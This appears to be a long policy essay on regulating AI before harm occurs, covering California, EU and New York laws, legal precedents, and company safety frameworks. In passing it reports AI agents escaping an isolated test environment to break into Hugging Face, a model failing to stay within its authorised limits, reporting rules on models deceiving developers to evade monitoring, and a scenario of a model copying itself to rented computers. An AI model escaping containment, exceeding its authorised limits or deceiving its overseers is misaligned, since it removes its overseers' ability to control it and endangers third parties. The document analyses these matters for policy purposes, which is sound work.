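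He was right that governments wouldn't be indifferent. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. In June, President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models. Ball reports in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that the administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

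But the fast response did not produce the precise law Ball had hoped for. Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes the restrictions to "mad executive scrambles" that officials often partly reverse. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that a strong AI law will still be hard to pass after the November 2026 elections. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, fewer than the 67 and 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto. After two years of waiting, legislators had much more evidence but had passed no comprehensive federal law.

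Since the veto of SB 1047, no catastrophe has happened that the bill would clearly have prevented. Its reporting rule would probably have covered the July break-in, but it is less clear whether a written safety plan would have made OpenAI isolate its agents properly.

Ball has changed his mind about some early action. He told the Lawfare podcast after the veto that disclosing safety plans was a good idea, and he supported SB 53 in 2025. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop advanced AI instead of particular models or uses (Ball 2025). After Mythos Preview, he wrote that leaving the industry alone was "unlikely to work". He wanted national transparency rules, government testing and private bodies to check companies' safety claims, but he still opposed licensing. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since taken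 a job building a policy team at OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the outcome.

Others drew different conclusions from the same year. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an immediate ban on superintelligence instead of waiting for another warning. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that agents like those at Hugging Face are a real risk, but expects familiar, less sweeping measures to be enough. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, now calls measures such as transparency laws "not enough". He explains that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on them because it was hard to persuade anyone to do more while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product.

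### How a demand for evidence can prevent evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can keep that evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of the information about their models and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report to help other researchers understand it.

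Companies also have a legal reason not to write problems down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone sue them.

Suppose ten AI companies each have one serious incident a year, but only two publish theirs. Legislators who wait to see five incidents in a year before requiring reports will never require them, even though ten happen every year. A reporting rule would reveal all ten if the companies obeyed it.

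Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce information and usually cost much less.

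They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They place Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the three passages sound alike. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, because someone who really lacked evidence would write much the same thing.

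The disagreement is also narrower than the comparison suggests. One of the main articles they criticize, published by Bommasani and others in 2024, asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. The 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues for Newsom recommends several kinds of policy that would generate evidence. Both groups would let a government require incident reports even when it could not yet justify banning a model.

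Governments can also learn about severe AI risks before incidents occur. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years made insurers put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Insurers would have to describe particular disasters and add up the losses, which could reveal how many hospitals or banks depend on the same software. But they would be no better than anyone else at estimating how often such disasters happen.

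### When gathering information becomes a restriction

The best argument against Casper and colleagues is that a process rule may lead to restrictions. *Guide to SB 1047* describes a warning from Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen that if a state creates regulators, they will look for more things to regulate. Casper and colleagues reply that someone would still have to decide on any later restriction, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a good answer if officials use the information sensibly, but they might overreact to a frightening report.

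The June 2026 order gives this objection some support. The Hoover Institution describes it as a voluntary programme under which companies share models with government testers, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ball says it nevertheless became a licensing system in practice, because the administration soon restricted access to two models. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a request. But if security fears prompted the restrictions, the administration might have imposed them without a testing programme.

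A legislature can make a hasty ban less likely by separating the power to collect information from the power to stop a release, and requiring a new law or a court's approval to use the second power. This would also slow down a justified ban.

Process rules can also fail by producing too little information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European duty to report depends on how one definition is read. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) questions whether disclosure is enough for a technology that the law treats as potentially catastrophic. Somebody still has to check that a company follows the plan it publishes.

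### Early warnings that proved right

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry, before anyone had measured any damage. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to the end of almost all CFC production.

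Molina and Rowland correctly warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, but they predicted a gradual loss around the world, not a hole over Antarctica. Scientists also lowered their estimates of the eventual global loss in the early 1980s, so a reviewer in 1984 might reasonably have concluded that the spray-can ban was excessive. Because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, each year of delay added to damage that nobody could quickly reverse.

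Casper and colleagues cite a history of the ozone debate in which a prediction of damage led people to look for it. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole owed more to luck, because British scientists had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. This supports routine monitoring, which can detect a problem even when the theory is wrong about where it is or how large it is. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because Molina and Rowland could rely on well-understood chemistry to predict that CFCs would damage ozone, and AI still has no equivalent.

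### Precautions that people later relaxed

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its likely danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

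No public health disaster followed, and the institutes began to relax the guidelines within about three years. Experiments had helped show that the feared infections were unlikely. In one, researchers in a high-security laboratory found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were much less infectious than the virus itself. The precautions delayed some useful research, and the biologist James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later regretted signing it. But the early rules allowed scientists to find out whether the precautions were needed.

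The National Institutes of Health could easily revise their guidelines on recombinant DNA as they learned more, because Congress passed none of the several laws its members proposed on the subject in 1977. A law that named forbidden experiments might have stayed in force much longer.

OpenAI acted early with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two graduate students had already built a comparable model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

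Delaying the release of GPT-2 wasn't a mistake, though critics regard the model as a false alarm because it was far weaker than models that people now use every day. OpenAI didn't know how people would use it, and the delay gave researchers nine months to study it and develop ways of detecting its text. The public lost little by waiting. However, the students' copy shows that one company acting alone can gain only limited time, and people still often cite the episode as a reason to doubt later warnings from AI companies.

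### Counting false alarms

In a broader review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which governments had supposedly regulated something harmless. They judged that only four were false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled whether it was, and in some the authorities had never acted on the warning.

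One of the four was the US response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in about one in 100,000 recipients. The other three were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

Hansen and Tickner took their 88 cases from examples that critics of regulation had chosen, which ought to have included an unusually large number of false alarms. Finding only four is therefore good evidence that the critics' examples were poor. It doesn't show that about 95% of warnings are correct, because the cases weren't a representative sample of warnings in general.

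Their definitions also kept the number of false alarms low. They did not count unresolved cases, even though some of those dangers might later prove imaginary, and they excluded warnings that no government acted on. Even when a danger was real, the rule against it may not have done more good than harm. Historians who collect ignored warnings, such as those about asbestos and tobacco, tend to choose ones that came true. To find out how often warnings are right, someone would have to collect all those made in a given year, before knowing the outcomes, and follow them for decades.

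### Badly aimed rules and lost benefits

Legislators who act early have to guess what dangerous systems will look like. SB 1047 determined which models it covered largely by the cost and computing power of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements increasingly came from work done after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it answers. A limit based on the initial training could therefore miss a dangerous model and cover a harmless one.

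The damage from such a mistake depends on what the rule requires. Casper and colleagues point out that if a government uses a crude limit to decide which companies must register their models, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms. If it uses the same limit to decide which models to ban, people may lose a useful product. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint about a recent bill, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits that the bill would ban.

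Early rules can also become as entrenched as the technology. Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours that his main worry was getting locked into a bad arrangement, which would bring about the future that regulation was meant to avoid. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors, and officials may be reluctant to relax it because they could be blamed for an accident. An expiry date would help, since legislators would then have to renew the rule or let it lapse.

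Delays also cost companies money. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that AI developers earn most of their profit on a model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up. A delay of several weeks could therefore remove much of that profit. The public's loss may be much smaller than the developer's if customers can use a slightly older model in the meantime.

Waiting can lead to bad rules too, because governments often write them in a hurry after a shock. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn that a backlash could bring measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They recommend steps that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. These include giving the government more information about how far AI companies have automated their own research, and improving society's ability to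 recover from disruption. They also want any new authority to be hard to misuse, which would rule out some of the stronger rules other people propose.

### Whether future risks crowd out present harms

Focusing early on hypothetical disasters may also distract people from harm that is already happening. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers made this criticism of an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. An editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday also lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

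Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked about their concerns.

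In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so this is good evidence that reading about one danger does not simply displace concern about another.

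The study is weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions immediately, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. A person can also say she is very worried about both discrimination and extinction, but a legislative committee with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which to prioritize. To test that part of the critics' case, researchers would need to study what committees debate and whom funders support.

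Some examples suggest that attention can shift away from harms AI already causes. Before the UK government's 2023 summit on AI safety, more than 100 organisations complained that it had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Its editors said that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, would deal with the wider subject. Those harms may still lose attention if governments take the other bodies less seriously.

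California legislators dealt with present harms even as they argued over SB 1047. In the month before he vetoed it, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including measures against sexual deepfakes and deceptive election material. One state in one year can't settle whether attention to future harms distracts from present ones, but some measures would help with both. For example, an office that collects reports about AI could, with enough staff, investigate reports from parents after a chatbot encouraged their child to self-harm and from engineers after their AI agents escaped a test.

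## What standards do laws and AI developers apply to harm that has not happened?

Legislators often regulate products before anyone has proved them harmful, and judges must then decide how much evidence officials need. Courts faced this question over lead, benzene and antibiotics long before it arose for AI. AI laws and AI companies' safety policies now set their own standards, some stricter than the courts' and some much weaker.

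### Three rulings on lead, benzene and antibiotics

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit explained that harm was hard to prove because people also absorb lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint, so nobody could isolate the effect of lead from cars.

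The companies argued that "endanger" required proof that harm had occurred or was at least probable. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes undamaged. He also treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of a lesser one. Another part of the same Act applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, so he inferred that Congress had chosen "endanger" deliberately.

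The EPA still needed to find a "significant" risk, and Wright noted that it had ordered a gradual reduction rather than an immediate ban. He compared the case with an earlier one about asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior, where the evidence was weaker but the feared harm was cancer. The court in that case ordered the mining company to stop dumping the waste within a reasonable time.

In 1980 the US Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, although it had very little evidence about exposures below ten. It presumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

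Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that before OSHA could tighten its limit on benzene exposure, it had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. He argued that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, just as few people consider driving unsafe despite its risks. OSHA did not have to wait for deaths, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. By OSHA's own figures, the new limit would cost employers about $266 million in equipment, plus running costs, and would reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers.

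Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, so the figures are not a binding rule. Industry witnesses had testified that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most about one in 2,000 for each worker, not far below Stevens's example of a significant risk. The risk may have been large enough, but OSHA lost because it had declined to estimate it. In 1987 OSHA assessed the risk and adopted the same limit of one part per million.

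A European court considered weaker evidence in 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes the case, which concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish evidence did not justify a ban. The EU's Council of Ministers nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

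The court, now called the General Court, ruled that officials do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but cannot rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Before acting, they must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. The court upheld the ban because several studies suggested that resistance could pass from animals to people, and resistance is almost impossible to reverse. As Segnana explains, the Council could reject its advisers' conclusions if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard, because deciding how much risk society should accept is a job for politicians.

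Each court was interpreting particular laws, and a legislature could choose a different standard for AI, but the courts' tests can still be applied to the evidence on Mythos Preview as a comparison. The model's successful attack on a simulated company network is well beyond conjecture, so it would probably satisfy the European test. Under the benzene test, a regulator would also have to show that the risk of serious misuse was significant, and a simulation alone can't show that. AI also differs from lead and benzene, because high doses of both had already poisoned people and the dispute was about lower doses. The harm seen from AI so far is limited, and people disagree about whether much greater harm could follow.

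### What AI laws count as a risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the European market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These companies must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

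The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, although the developer can dispute this. The definition compares a model with other models and does not measure how much damage it could do, so it would cover the most advanced model even if that model were harmless, and might exclude a dangerous model that was less advanced.

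This makes more sense as a way of choosing which models to investigate than as a definition of danger. People know least about the newest models, and much of what the Act requires is testing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using computing power as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny. They say it is too poor an indicator of risk to decide whether a company may release a model.

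California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by the scale of the harm and by what the model would have to do. The harm threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

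SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a library or a search engine, but not a rival's chatbot, to argue that its model adds no risk. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk but does not state how probable a risk must be to count as material, so the term leaves about as much to judgement as "significant" did in the benzene case.

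New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's definition, but gives developers less time to report incidents than California does. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

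| Law | Harm it is meant to prevent | Main duty before any harm | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Foreseeable large-scale damage from the most advanced general-purpose models | Test the model and reduce its risks | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
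| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours |

The planning duties in these laws apply even if no one has been harmed. Large developers in California must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks that could arise from models they use internally, including models they have never released.

### Reporting duties that mostly begin after harm

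The rules for reporting incidents are less forward-looking. Gomez and colleagues, who examined the AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026, found that most reporting duties begin only once harm has occurred. For example, anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers produced in training, can run the model, but SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. All four kinds of serious incident in the AI Act also involve harm, with a partial exception for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

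The clearest exception in SB 53 is for deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody is hurt, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

Waiting for harm is a problem because the people who see the cause usually can't see the effect. If criminals copy a model in March and use it in an attack in June, the developer may know only about the theft, and the victims have no way to connect the attack with it. The state could have helped most in March, when no one was obliged to tell it anything. Developers also have little incentive to volunteer the information, which Gomez and colleagues consider a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

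One proposal is to require early reporting when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. It is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The proposal also notes that no binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses, while international aviation rules require investigators to examine them.

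This gap could matter for the July break-in at Hugging Face, which killed and injured no one. Under SB 53, OpenAI's duty to report it would therefore probably depend on the rule about deception. The agents escaped their isolated environment during a test designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the rule applied. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice go further than the Act requires by agreeing to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, within five days.

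Gomez and colleagues also criticise how the laws measure harm. Developers have no agreed way to judge what counts as "serious harm to a person's health" under the AI Act. The figures in SB 53 are clear, but a data breach that caused documented distress among 10,000 people could fall far below them. European rules for computer failures at banks use more moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours. For continuous harms, such as distress among chatbot users, Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators establish a normal rate and require a report when it rises sharply. But companies don't yet measure such harms in comparable ways, so nobody knows the normal rate.

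A broad duty to report possible harm could leave regulators with too many trivial reports. A short list of triggers, like the list of diseases, would reduce that number but might miss important cases. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents and had to discard the alleged ricin plot in India because no one had confirmed that AI was involved. Their criteria allow reports before harm occurs but require some evidence that AI is part of the cause, and that evidence may be missing when an early warning would be most useful.

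### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

AI companies began publishing their own safety standards in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies took adequate precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's standards, called the Preparedness Framework, gives five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025).

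OpenAI uses "plausible" to mean roughly that someone can give a threat model, and "measurable" to mean that testers can measure how close a model is to having the capability. A danger is "net new" if people couldn't cause the same harm, on the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021. This baseline is fixed, like SB 53's, and it predates ChatGPT.

Capabilities in three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several others, including help with nuclear weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, in a category for further research. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a company deciding what to test, but a danger can fail this requirement just because nobody has yet devised a good test. Its absence from the main list is therefore not evidence that it is small.

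OpenAI also requires severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $6.34 billion Binance theft exceeded California's figure but fell far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's final criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for people to correct them, so distress among chatbot users would not qualify, however many people it affected.

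Coggins and colleagues object that the framework calls for systematic tests in only three of 24 categories of AI risk from a widely used catalogue. This count makes the framework look narrower than it is, because the other categories include problems such as environmental damage and models that work better for some groups than others. These problems are real, but they are unlikely to kill thousands of people at once, and a company can deal with them through other policies. Coggins and colleagues make a more serious criticism about who makes the final decision on a dangerous model.

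### Capabilities that developers cannot rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. Part of the reason was a company trial in which participants wrote much better plans for a biological attack with the model's help. Anthropic added filters to block dangerous biological questions and answers, and tightened security against theft of the model. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

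Under this standard, uncertainty counts against the product. OSHA tried to apply a similar presumption to benzene, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency that power. A company can adopt the presumption for its own models. The precautions for Opus 4 also left most customers free to use the model almost as before, so the company could justify them with much weaker evidence than a ban would need.

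"Cannot rule out" can refer to different probabilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and runs a test that would detect it 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 8%. To get that chance below 1%, the developer would need a test that detected the ability about 98% of the time. Two companies with the same results could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one accepts an 8% chance and the other requires less than 1%.

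Better tests would let developers rule out more capabilities, but a company that wants to avoid a definite answer benefits from poor ones. It can add filters, say it is being cautious, and never run the expensive trial that might show the model needs much stronger protection. The standard works best as a temporary measure while the company gathers more evidence.

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 than it had for Opus 4. Mythos Preview had found and exploited real software flaws, whereas Anthropic had only been unable to rule out a dangerous ability in Opus 4. Filters had seemed sufficient for Opus 4, but Anthropic did not trust any existing safeguards to prevent serious misuse of the newer model.

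On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its April 2025 framework. Under the framework, a model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whereas the main safeguards for the lower level, "High", are required before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

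Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers, with a wider release to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities. OpenAI was willing to sell a model at its highest level of danger, five months after Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. The two companies seem to have disagreed less about what their models could do than about whether refusals and filters would stop determined attackers, which a capability test can't settle.

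OpenAI based its next decision on a model's propensity to exceed its authorised limits, which a list of dangerous capabilities would not have revealed. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within those limits in internal tests. OpenAI has since published a safety report on a later version, GPT-6.2.

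### Why developers set limits on capabilities and not on risk

Other industries often set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK, regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year. They regard a chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

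AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues gave an early explanation of this choice in 2024. Developers can test a model's capabilities, but estimating the risk of harm is harder because there have been few serious AI incidents and no one understands well why models fail. The information needed for an estimate is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who is planning attacks.

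Suppose that two groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI, and that a government allows a new model to add at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a successful attack each year. The model could then make each attempt up to six times as likely to succeed without exceeding the limit. A developer could use this sixfold increase as its capability threshold.

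If ten groups were trying, the model could at most double each group's chance of success. If there were still two groups but each already had a one-in-10,000 chance, the model could make them at most 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the limit would be 51 times as likely. Nobody knows the number of groups or their existing chances well enough to choose between these limits.

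But a developer that sets a capability threshold directly, such as a fivefold increase, still accepts some level of risk without stating what it is. It may also be far stricter about biology than about hacking without realising it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies tended to consider whether a capability could cause a disaster but neglect how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict when few attackers could get the model or when defences are good, and too lenient if the number of attackers grows and the company doesn't revise the threshold.

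A limit on risk gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to estimate the risk just below the limit. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate separate steps, so that none of them controls the final answer. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears much of the danger.

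Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that capability thresholds vary considerably between companies and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A government that waits for companies to agree that a model is dangerous might act too late.

One proposal is that governments prepare for many kinds of AI crisis without first ranking them by probability. The UK's national risk assessment, by contrast, leaves out dangers more than two years away or with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year. Before 2020 the country had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Under the proposal, officials would imagine a model that had copied itself to rented computers, then check who would detect it and who had the legal power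 to shut it down.

In a small trial of this method, the ability to mobilise institutions and act with other countries was useful in most of the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues warn against relying on this ranking, because they rated only 13 of 65 government abilities and no more than two people rated each. Their approach seems best suited to inexpensive preparations. It can show that a government needs the power to shut down a data centre, but officials would still need evidence about a particular model before using that power.

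### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

When a company says its model is too dangerous to release, it also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful. Schneier made this complaint when he called Anthropic's project for Mythos Preview a PR move. Critics often cite the delayed release of GPT-2, which later looked harmless. They also argue that warnings can favour large companies, because frightened legislators may write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

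The accusation can mean that a company invented a danger, or that it publicised a real one to help sales. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview are outside evidence that the danger was not invented. The charge of selective publicity has more support, because the many mistaken reports about cURL suggest that Anthropic's large totals overstated how much the model had found.

Warning people about a model can also hurt the company that made it by leading to lawsuits or government restrictions. If Ball is right about how quickly a new model's profits fall, withholding one is an expensive way to advertise it, although limited access can also attract large customers. Most industries with a dangerous product have had an incentive to play down the danger. The D.C. Circuit noted that makers of lead additives had refused for years to accept growing evidence that lead from cars added significantly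 to the lead in people's bodies. Even if a company has a commercial motive for a warning, the warning may be true.

A company's actions are often more informative than its announcement. A company can easily say that a danger cannot be ruled out, but one that pauses its own work or turns away customers gives up something of value. Publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat a test also makes exaggeration riskier. SB 53 may discourage exaggeration too, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This wording appears to cover exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one.

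### Whether the safety frameworks bind anyone

Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any precautions. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group and can reject its advice or decide without it. They say the chief executive also helped lead the board committee that oversees these decisions, but this seems to be a mistake, since OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would be independent and chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Coggins and colleagues also stress that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

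Their conclusion depends partly on a strict use of the word "demand". They say the framework demands nothing because it is only a document that people can ignore. The same is true of a statute until a court or regulator enforces it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone outside the company can make it keep its promises, and in April 2025 hardly anyone could.

Competition gives companies a reason to weaken those promises. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company would achieve little if a less careful rival took its place. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, however dangerous their models become. Mengesha and colleagues expect commercial pressure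 to defeat voluntary restraint unless governments can verify and enforce companies' promises.

Companies have nevertheless held models back when no law required it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that voluntary standards can influence a company, but each company could have decided otherwise. Outsiders also can't know how often companies have overruled their safety staff without disclosing it.

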